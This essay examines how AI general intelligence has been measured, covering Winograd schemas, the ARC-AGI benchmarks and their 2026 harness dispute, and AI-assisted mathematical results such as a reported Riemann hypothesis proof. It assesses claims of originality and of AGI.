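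Epoch AI suggests entering AI in contests where people already judge one another's work, such as the best-paper award at a machine-learning conference or a short-story competition. These contests weren't created to test AI, and their judges have no answer key.

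## What happened to the tests built to expose what AI lacked?

Some researchers build tests around tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. If the difference comes from an ability that machines lack, a machine that passes should have gained it. The Winograd schemas and the ARC-AGI puzzles are the best-known tests of this kind. AI has beaten the schemas and almost all of the ARC-AGI tests, but people still disagree about what it gained.

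### Winograd schemas

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If we change "big" to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so people seem to work out what "it" refers to from what they know about objects and containers.

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed pairs like this as a test of machine intelligence, naming them after Terry Winograd, who had published an early example in 1972. Levesque wanted something better than the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation and can do well by joking and evading questions. He and his colleagues also tried to rule out shortcuts. They warned against pairs such as "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" and the same sentence with "carcinogenic" in place of "pregnant",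 because pills can't be pregnant and women can't be carcinogenic. Pairing the sentences also helps to catch guesswork, since a program that ignores the changed word will give the same answer twice and get only one sentence in each pair right.

In a 2016 contest, the best program solved 58% of a set of similar pronoun problems. By 2019, language models could solve about 90% of the original schemas, roughly as many as people do, after extra training on tens of thousands of similar sentences.

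Few researchers concluded that these models had common sense, since they still made elementary mistakes about everyday objects. Some schemas could be solved with shortcuts after all. Others apparently needed less understanding than their designers had thought, which is the kind of revision Benson-Tilsen calls the missing update. But the method that beat the schemas, training a large network on a lot of text, also led to today's far more capable models. The 2019 scores overstated what those models understood but were a good guide to which method to pursue, much as Hardt found with ImageNet.

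### Intelligence as efficiency

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in a 2019 paper called *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a fixed task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy as much skill as they like with training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his measure is

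$$\text{intelligence}\;\propto\;\underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}}\left[\frac{\text{skill reached}\times\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}\right]$$

Priors are what the system knows at the start, experience is what it has practised on, and generalisation difficulty is how far the task differs from both. Suppose two students with no relevant knowledge reach the same mark in the same subject, one after ten hours of practice and the other after a thousand. On this measure, the first is a hundred times as intelligent. Nobody can calculate the full version for a real system, because it defines these quantities by the length of the shortest computer programs that produce certain results, which no general method can find.

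Chollet therefore built a test that tries to hold the priors constant. It uses no language and assumes only knowledge that children acquire early, such as that objects persist, how to count small numbers and what symmetry is. Each puzzle in this test, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one of the published puzzles, a copy of the whole pattern replaces each coloured square, and an empty block replaces each empty square. Here is a smaller version, with 1 for a coloured square and 0 for an empty one:

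$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\1&0&1&0\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The top right square is empty, so the top right quarter of the answer is empty, and each of the other quarters repeats the original pattern. The next puzzle might be about filling in enclosed areas, where this rule would not help.

### The first two versions

The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles. Making language models larger hardly helped. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, GPT-4.5 scored only about 10% on the first version of the test, while people consistently scored above 95%. Chollet concluded that larger models were storing more skills without getting better at unfamiliar problems.

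In June 2024, Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched the ARC Prize, a million-dollar contest, to find out whether AGI needed new ideas. ARC Prize argued that progress toward AGI had stalled because every notable system relied on the same approach. That December, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had included the public practice puzzles in o3's training.

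Both sides can cite this result. Larger models alone had failed for years, and success came only with the shift to reasoning models. If that shift counts as a conceptual breakthrough, it supports Chollet's view that new ideas were needed. People who expect developers to find such ideas whenever they need them can reply that this one took only about five years, and that OpenAI had not developed it just to solve coloured grids.

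Chollet's group released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with harder puzzles that people with no training could still solve. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's contest, gives a winning score of 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle, among 1,455 teams. In its review of the contest, ARC Prize (2025) highlighted "refinement loops", in which a system repeatedly improves a candidate solution, and said that AGI still needed new ideas.

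According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, ARC-AGI-2 was also effectively saturated by March 2026, a year after its release, largely because of the software developers had built around the models. ARC Prize now lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* introduced the third version in March 2026, which replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to explore, work out what each action does, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it.

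The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* summarises the ARC Prize Foundation's analysis of 160 attempts at games. The models often understood individual effects without seeing how the game worked as a whole, or mistook an unfamiliar game for a famous one. In one game, the player has to line up a bucket before dipping it to reproduce a picture in paint, but the game doesn't explain this. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed by its fourth action that one command turned the bucket and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never worked out how to combine them. In another game, which was about combinations of keys, GPT-5.5 thought it might be playing the arcade game Breakout.

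The scoring rewards efficiency as well as success. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the AI takes $a$, its score for completing the level is

$$s=\left[\min\left(1,\frac{h}{a}\right)\right]^2$$

If the baseline for a level is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Using fewer actions than the baseline earns no extra credit, so an AI can't make up for a slow level by beating the baseline on another.

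The Decoder reports that the baseline comes from the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. A typical person would therefore score well below 100%. Somebody who finished every level but used 1.5 times as many actions as the baseline would score 44%. ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that people can finish them all, not that they would score 100%.

Squaring also gives a moderately inefficient player a very low score. If a model completed every level with the same efficiency relative to the baseline, a score of 7.8% would mean that it took about 3.6 times as many actions as the baseline, 30.2% about 1.8 times as many, and 62.7% about 1.3 times. Real models failed some levels, so these figures don't describe how they played, but they show that a model can score low even if it completes many levels.

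### From below 1% to 100%

Every leading model scored below 1% at the launch in March. GPT-5.5 then scored 0.43%, in a run that cost about $10,000, and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. After GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, the blogger Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called the result both scandalously bad and scandalously good. People could beat the same games fairly easily, but the score was about 18 times that of OpenAI's previous model. He added that, if the trend continued, models would saturate the test by the end of the year.

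They did so within two months, if we accept scores from a different harness. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. A provider's adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses older parts of a long session. These are the main results:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---:|---:|
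| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the standard-harness scores for the last three models. The models rank differently in the two columns. GPT-6.2 Astra has a perfect score with the adapter but trails Fable 5.2 by almost 11 points without it. The adapter scores are also now too close together to separate the leading models, but the standard-harness scores still separate them.

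The ARC Prize Foundation announced the results of its 2026 contests on 4 December. Entrants had to supply open-source systems that could run without an internet connection, so they couldn't simply use the models in the table. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed for the Austrian Fields Model Initiative, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%. Three other teams also passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. Nobody had reached that threshold before, according to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but nobody won that contest's $700,000 grand prize.

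### One model, two scores

ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 37 points apart, on launch day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The gap became the most disputed result in the test's history, though the argument had begun in July.

After Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol could reach 38.3%, far above its official 7.8%, with two settings that preserved its reasoning and condensed its history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize may also have used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered, in which case the standard harness did not treat the two companies alike.

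Chollet replied that a harness is unacceptable if somebody designed it for the benchmark or built knowledge of the games into it, but that settings any customer can use for any purpose are acceptable if the tester reports them along with the cost. The adapter seems to meet that condition. Live Science describes it as inaccessible to rival developers, while TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that it uses documented features available to any developer. Both descriptions can be true, because a customer can use the settings with OpenAI's models but Anthropic can't use them to test Claude.

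ARC Prize's detailed results suggest that Astra did worse with the standard harness mainly because it lost its memory. With that harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it stayed between 98.4% and 99.9% over the same range, and TNW reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with reasoning turned off. Perhaps Astra spent most of the extra reasoning in the standard harness rediscovering what it had already worked out. The adapter was also cheaper. At high effort, Astra scored 99.9% for $18,817 with the adapter and 54.8% for $40,705 with the standard harness.

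Other results fit this explanation. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level, although its official score was only 30.2%. In one of the winning papers from the December contest, a model had a complete record of what it had seen and done, and could search it with code.

Which score is more informative depends on the comparison. The people who set the human baseline remembered their earlier moves, so the adapter gives a fairer comparison between Astra and people. The standard harness is closer to testing how well a person could play with no memory except a page of notes. It gives every model the same simple interface, which helps when comparing developers, but it favors models that write good notes, an advantage that may not matter in practice.

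Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% come from different harnesses, so they shouldn't be compared directly, although that comparison spread most widely after the launch. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Sol would have scored much higher on a harness that preserves reasoning. A forum user called intenex quoted an estimate of about 30% from ARC Prize's scorecard. Astra's improvement over Sol was large on either harness.

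OpenAI also gave reporters a draft with a score of 98.6% before publishing 99.9%. Critics at Stanford called this kind of change "benchmaxxing", or repeating an evaluation under different conditions until the score improves. Both scores match runs in ARC Prize's table, one at maximum effort and the other at high effort, so OpenAI seems to have switched to the better run. The switch added 1.3 points, which is trivial compared with the effect of the harness.

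### Better reasoning or more practice?

Even with the harness settled, Astra could have improved because its general ability to make sense of unfamiliar situations grew, or because OpenAI trained it on many games of the same type.

The way Astra played supports the first explanation. ARC Prize observed that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the action and plan ahead. Earlier models had failed at this because they noticed single effects but didn't combine them. Astra also took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, which a system that tried moves at random until something worked could not have done.

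These figures could still reflect practice, however, because ARC-AGI-3 counts a model's actions during the game but not the games it trained on beforehand. Chollet's definition, by contrast, divides skill by everything a system already knew or had practised. The human testers had not practised this kind of game. A model that had played thousands of similar ones would know what goals and controls to expect, so it could find the answer in fewer actions without being any better at learning.

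Such training would be fairly easy to arrange. The foundation released 25 games to the public, developers could produce more in the same style, and a computer can check whether a player has won, so the task suits reinforcement learning very well. Before the launch, Chollet warned that scores would rise fast if the big laboratories targeted the test directly "like they did for ARC-2". His remark makes targeted training of Astra plausible but is not evidence that OpenAI did it.

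ARC Prize's scores also suggest that skill at one version does not carry over reliably to the next. Inkling 2 Small, from the start-up Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, close to the 83.9% of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. On the games of ARC-AGI-3, Inkling scored 2.55% and Sonnet 72.44%. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on the second version and 5.81% on the third. ARC Prize's summary table doesn't show which harness each score came from, so different harnesses may explain part of the gap between Inkling and Sonnet, but probably not all of a 28-fold difference. These results support ARC Prize's claim that the third version tests additional abilities. They also mean that a high score on the second version was weaker evidence of general reasoning than it seemed.

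Results outside the ARC series are mixed. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 61 points on its overall index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that Astra did worse in areas such as customer support, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents. By contrast, Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported that Epoch AI put Astra clearly ahead of every other model in its index at the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also gives the model a score of 98% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems. Astra had clearly improved at more than games, but if its general reasoning had grown as much as its ARC-AGI-3 score, it is odd that its Artificial Analysis score didn't rise above Sol's.

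In the December contest, a specialised model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. This can't be compared exactly with the 24% that won the previous year's contest, because the public and private puzzles differ. But the model is tiny by current standards, not much bigger than AlexNet was in 2012, and it can solve a good share of the puzzles without being able to do much else. Success at these puzzles is therefore not enough to establish general ability. Astra may still have succeeded in a different way, since a general model may use general abilities where a small one uses tricks.

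The most likely explanation seems to be a mixture. Astra is much better than earlier models at learning how a small, closed world works, and practice on similar worlds may also have contributed. Outsiders can't tell how much the practice contributed because they can't see what was in Astra's training.

Efficiency can also be measured in energy or money. In a footnote, ARC Prize calculates that a person's brain uses about 0.03 kilowatt-hours in a 90-minute testing session, electricity worth roughly $0.006, or less than a tenth of a cent per game. Astra's best run cost almost $19,000. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it leaves out the wages people need. But ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and a model that takes fewer actions than people may still use far more energy or money.

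### "Welcome to the AGI era"

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was not unreasonable to believe that the AGI era had begun, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads this as a claim about history, just as one might date the smartphone era from a phone that lacked most of today's features. Brockman suggested that people would one day look back and say that AGI was created around that time, perhaps with this model. But Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim to have built AGI.

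ARC-AGI-3 could not have settled the question under OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. Other launch results were more relevant. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate multi-step business processes. Neither score includes a comparison with people, but they hardly suggest that Astra can take over most office work.

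Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it wasn't changing its criteria after the fact.

### What Chollet concluded

In February 2026, before the launch, Chollet predicted that models would saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, depending on how directly laboratories targeted it. After Astra's result, he wrote that progress had been about twice as fast as he had expected and that its speed would surprise many people. He also moved his AGI forecast earlier, according to Pixel Magazine.

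The early result should have surprised him less if OpenAI trained heavily on similar games, because he had predicted that such training would raise scores quickly. If it didn't, he had underestimated how fast models were getting better at unfamiliar tasks, which is a stronger reason to expect AGI sooner.

Each version has lasted less time than the one before. The first lasted about five years, the second about one, and the third five months, or longer if only the standard harness counts. This pattern fits Demski's whack-a-mole argument, and ARC Prize intends the series to work this way. It describes each new benchmark as part of a feedback loop with AI's progress, and aims to measure the remaining gap between current systems and AGI.

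In 2025 the foundation's ARC Prize home page carried the slogan "AGI remains unsolved. New ideas still needed." After AI systems' success in 2026, the foundation is looking for a different gap. Faisal reports that it is developing ARC-AGI-4, which it plans to launch in the first quarter of 2027, to test whether AI can create genuinely new ideas as well as apply known ones. The foundation calls this the invention gap. Benson-Tilsen has described a similar gap since 2023.

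ARC-AGI-4 isn't out yet, so nobody can say how AI will do on it. In the existing series, only ARC-AGI-3 under restrictions remains unsolved. The best model scores 81.2% on the standard harness, and the best open system in the contest scored 72.56%. ARC-AGI-4 may also be harder to mark. Designers knew the correct grid for each earlier puzzle and the winning position for each game in advance, but marking invention would require recognising ideas they hadn't thought of.

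## Do AI's discoveries of 2026 show original thinking?

Unsolved problems avoid part of this difficulty. A model can't have memorised an answer that nobody has, but people or a computer can often check a proposed answer. Such problems test the suspicion that AI only recombines what it was shown. Around the start of 2025, Benson-Tilsen predicted that in the next few years language models probably would not invent many interesting mathematical concepts, do insightful science on their own, or match the models of the time with 300 times less training data.

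An earlier version of the first prediction had a deadline. Soon after Benson-Tilsen's July 2023 post, a commenter suggested to him that his view implied no language model would produce, within three years, a new concept used by at least a tenth of the people in some field. Benson-Tilsen roughly agreed, except for marginal cases in which a model helped somebody find a concept. The three years ended in July 2026, just as AI began to solve many famous problems.

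### The record in mathematics

In late July, researchers announced that two conjectures, one 30 years old and the other 153, were false. On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results that an internal version of Astra had produced on long-standing problems. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*, the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers at once. Daily Maverick's *Has the kingdom of mathematics fallen?* (2026) reports that they contained more than 372 full or partial proofs, and that computers had formally verified about 300.

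One of the autumn's results concerns the multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The usual way to multiply two $n$-by-$n$ matrices takes about $n^3$ steps. Researchers write the fewest possible steps as roughly $n^\omega$, and decades of work had shown that $\omega$ is at most about 2.37. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that $\omega$ is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. When $n$ is 10,000, $n^3$ is a trillion and $n^{9/4}$ is a billion, though constant factors also affect the actual number of steps. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and the November proof shows that no method can have a lower exponent. Many researchers had expected $\omega$ to be 2, so a model that repeated expert opinion would have given the wrong answer.

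Another result concerns minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the smallest total length that connect every point in a network. Since the 1990s, researchers have known a method whose expected running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, but it depends on random choices. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published one that is just as fast without randomness. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified what it produced.

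A list of successes reveals little about how often AI fails. A writer at Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried before its August announcement. If so, ten successes would have taken at least 200 attempts. A low success rate doesn't make a proof less original, but it means the published results could come from problems that happened to suit AI.

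One way to deal with this is to choose the problems without considering which ones AI has solved. The LessWrong writer djbinder did so in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. The recent rate was at least 68 times the earlier average. The ranking measures how much mathematicians discuss a problem, which needn't match how much new thinking it requires. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) likewise calls the rate of solutions from existing lists a crude measure, because each contribution is hard to value.

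djbinder also checked whether AI mainly finds counterexamples, which can sometimes come from a long search with little insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The experience of Hugo Duminil-Copin, a 2022 Fields medalist, is also hard to explain by selective reporting. Daily Maverick reports that the October papers solved every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public, including in grant proposals. He had chosen those problems because they mattered to his field, long before OpenAI knew which ones its model could solve.

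### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Benchmark designers have tried to make this kind of test more systematic. In February 2026, Epoch AI added a set of unsolved problems to FrontierMath, its collection of advanced mathematics questions. Mathematicians contribute problems they want solved, each with a program that checks proposed solutions. Greg Burnham, who prefers tests built from tasks people already care about, reviews every problem.

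The format suits problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, any group of six people includes three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. A group of five can avoid both, and a computer can confirm that a proposed arrangement does so by checking all ten sets of three. Such questions belong to Ramsey theory and become extremely difficult for larger groups and more complicated patterns. Dahlgren (2026) reports in *AI for mathematics* that by late March, researchers had obtained solutions to one Ramsey-style problem in the set from Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Since models from three companies solved it, the solution probably didn't depend on a rare insight by one model.

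Understanding AI reported that AI had solved 3 of the 50 problems by early August, mostly among the less interesting ones. That 6% is an actual success rate, unlike the guess about OpenAI's conjectures, but it predates GPT-6 Astra's release and the autumn's discoveries.

The problem must also be one that nobody has already solved, even if it is listed as open. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier without the site recording it. An AI that finds a forgotten proof has done something useful, much like noticing that Gallager had anticipated Pearl, but it didn't come up with the idea.

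FrontierMath's use of programs to check answers also limits which problems it can include. A program can confirm that an arrangement has the right properties, but it can't determine whether a new definition will interest mathematicians. Burnham has found that AI is not very good at coming up with suitable problems, which have to be unsolved, reasonably interesting and easy to verify.

### Whose ideas proved the Riemann hypothesis?

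The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. To state it precisely, let $\Lambda(n)$ equal $\log p$ when $n$ is a power of a prime $p$, and 0 otherwise. The sum of these values up to $X$ is close to $X$, and the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the error is never much larger than $\sqrt{X}$:

$$\left|\sum_{n\le X}\Lambda(n)-X\right|\le C\sqrt{X}\,(\log X)^2$$

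for some constant $C$ and every $X\ge 2$.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, two independent groups of Lean experts confirmed that it was correct, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

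The proof descends from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a simpler setting where polynomials play the role of whole numbers. Stepanov needed to show that certain equations have few solutions. Suppose there are $N$ solutions, and we can build a polynomial of degree $D$ that has a zero at each of them, repeated $m$ times. A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros, counting repeats, so

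$$mN\le D,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad N\le \frac{D}{m}$$

The more often each zero repeats, the tighter the limit on $N$. Derivatives show how often a zero repeats. For example, $(x-2)^3$ has a triple zero at 2, and its first two derivatives are also zero there. But whole numbers such as 7 have no derivative of this kind, so Stepanov's method had no obvious counterpart for them.

In a note published with the proof, Alpöge credits OpenAI with an important clue, an argument it had published that he recognised as Stepanov's without the repeated zeros. To replace the repeats, he and Claude tried a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift replaces one repetition. Alpöge had steered the project toward a setting where this might succeed, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be, about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts for a sum up to $X$, or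 about 1,000 for the primes up to a million. He expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and wrote that Claude had made tens of comparable contributions.

A person chose the problem, saw a connection to an old proof and guided the search, while Claude supplied at least one crucial idea and much of the technical work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* notes that Alpöge isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. His description of them relies on a machine-written summary, and he warned that it might make no sense. He also works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and went public that week. The account of who contributed what comes mainly from him, though none of this affects whether the proof is correct.

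The ideas are easier to trace in OpenAI's model's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which allows a larger error than the Riemann hypothesis does, of roughly $X^\theta$ for some fixed $\theta$ below 1. The model explained the argument in a 199-page paper. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times that the proof uses many things "that people had toyed with" but had never managed to put together. The model's new idea here was the combination. Keating's first impression of the full Riemann proof was that it uses "completely different ingredients".

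### Solving problems and forming concepts

Few people had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that users of the forecasting site Metaculus were predicting one in about 2035. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had said 35 days before the announcement that a proof needed something beyond current AI, and suggested "maybe 2050".

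But surprise at the date doesn't show that the proof contains a new concept. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recounts Tao's remark in March that mathematicians value the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure a proof needs either a new type of mathematics or a new link between previously unconnected areas. If the proof relies on a new link, which is a kind of recombination, it will show that recombination can go much further than most people thought. Demski argued something close to this about the "deductive closure" of human knowledge. Benson-Tilsen's missing update would also apply, since the problem would have needed less new theory than mathematicians believed.

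Mathematicians can't yet say how original the proof is. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify it, told the Hindustan Times that "we just don't know what the proof is". James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said it was too early to tell how much of it was a deep conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing techniques. He had been more definite in the summer about an earlier result by Claude on the distribution of primes, telling Scientific American that the problem needed "a new real idea" and that Claude's paper seemed to supply one.

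The form of the Riemann proof has slowed efforts to understand it. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports Alpöge's figure of about 60,000 pages for a written version. Others soon cut the Lean code to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000, less than half a percent of the original. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that some Fields medallists are beginning to follow the argument. If the proof contains new concepts, they should be easier to recognise in the shorter version.

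Even a brilliant new step in a proof may not be a concept in Benson-Tilsen's sense. Mathematicians want to know why statements are true as well as whether they are, and they often find out why by inventing concepts that later work can build on, which they call theory building. Negative numbers are a simple example, because they make it possible to subtract three from two.

Benson-Tilsen has pointed out that novelty alone is easy to produce. A short program could print thousands of definitions by combining known properties of shapes, and a few would probably be new and useful. He would be impressed if an AI had been the first to think of one of the standard notions of curvature, which mathematicians use to describe how surfaces and spaces bend. To conclude that AGI was much closer, he would want to see a model produce new concepts as good as a human scientist's, at a similar rate, in a field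 that needs them.

By that standard, his first prediction has held so far. When a commenter reviewed the predictions and judged that AI had probably produced a couple of such concepts but not many, Benson-Tilsen asked for the best example. He had already conceded that AI might form some concepts in a limited way, but large numbers of good ones would still surprise him. The prediction could fail even if AI makes no further progress, because mathematicians have barely begun to read the autumn's proofs and it takes time to find out whether a concept is useful.

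Before the discoveries of 2026, Benson-Tilsen had also said that AI would do very impressive things on "highly algebraic" problems, roughly those that people can solve by manipulating concepts they already have. But he admitted that he couldn't reliably tell in advance which problems those were. His view is compatible with the Riemann proof, but it gave little reason to expect that AI could find one. If he can call any problem algebraic once AI has solved it, no list of solved problems could count against his view. New concepts from AI that mathematicians adopt would be better evidence of original thinking.

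People also still choose most of the problems. Alpöge had wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis since his student days, and he praised the people at OpenAI for their good taste in problems. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, suggests in an interview that the next benchmark should ask AI for interesting conjectures, according to a summary in Web Directions' *AI and the future of math*. He ranks inventing definitions even higher. Such a benchmark might not need humans to judge everything. A good concept often shortens a long explanation, so developers could reward a model for shortening proofs, which a computer can measure. If that worked, developers could train models even to form concepts, as we would expect from the retry argument.

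Mathematics could soon run short of good problems if AI solves them without suggesting comparably good new ones. Defector argues that good conjectures are a limited resource, which mathematicians replenish while struggling with old ones. Matt Zaremsky and his colleagues had spent four years on the Boone-Higman conjecture, making about one breakthrough a year. According to Daily Maverick, he compared the experience to slowly uncovering a dinosaur skeleton, only for a company to blow up the site with dynamite and hand over the bones.

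### Insightful science without help

Whether the second prediction has failed depends on what counts as science and what counts as human help. Khanna, Putterman and Song said their method arose "with minimal human intellectual intervention", so if theoretical computer science counts as science, AI has come very close to doing insightful science on its own. People still picked the problem and turned the result into a readable paper, but researchers often do the same for a junior colleague without claiming the idea as their own.

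It is less clear whether AI has made original discoveries in the experimental sciences. In September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new system of enzymes resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (*Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, October 2026). He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists couldn't see them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific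 discovery on its own?*, September 2026).

If Anthropic is right that its staff gave Claude little guidance, Claude found the system independently, even though the Copenhagen team found it first. Benson-Tilsen would count that as having the idea "originarily". If Mestre is right, Claude did the searching but people supplied some of the insight. To judge which account is right, outsiders would need a full record of what Anthropic's staff told the agents and what they changed along the way. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do, so it was too soon to say how insightful the discovery was.

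AI has also failed at harder questions in physics. Defector mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without arriving at a realistic quantum theory of gravity. This is weak evidence against AI, since physicists have failed at the same problem for decades. But a theory about the world eventually has to pass an experiment, and a proof checker can't replace that test.

The second prediction therefore looks wrong or nearly wrong for mathematics and theoretical computer science, but remains open for experimental science. Benson-Tilsen now tries to avoid phrases like "do science research" because they cover very different kinds of work. He compares them to "programming", which can mean adjusting a button or inventing an algorithm. This is a fair point, but it also means his own prediction was too vague to be clearly right or wrong.

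### The same ability from less data

The year's discoveries are barely relevant to the third prediction, because models made them after training on enormous amounts of text. If a model of early 2025 had learned from 15 trillion tokens, a new one would have to match it after learning from 50 billion. The closest claim that Benson-Tilsen has discussed is a 20-fold reduction, to 750 billion in this example, which is still 15 times too many. He didn't find that very surprising, since a lot of training text is useless and developers can leave it out.

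This prediction has held, but the evidence is weak. Companies that already have the text gain little by using only 1/300 of it, so perhaps nobody has seriously tried. Benson-Tilsen first had a 1,000-fold or 10,000-fold reduction in mind, but lowered it to 300-fold because people had asked for the least impressive thing that AI wouldn't manage.

He doesn't treat data efficiency as decisive either. If a model performed like GPT-4 after learning from less than ten times as much text as a well-read adult has read, he would be confused and somewhat more worried, but wouldn't necessarily conclude that AGI was imminent.

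## Could one set of tests measure general intelligence as a whole?

None of the achievements of 2026 settled whether AI is generally intelligent, partly because each drew on only some human abilities. A broader approach is to list the abilities that make up human intelligence, test an AI system on all of them and compare its results with people's. If researchers agreed on such a set of tests, companies would find it harder to announce AGI on their own terms. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), when Greg Brockman welcomed people to the AGI era, he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra met the definition.

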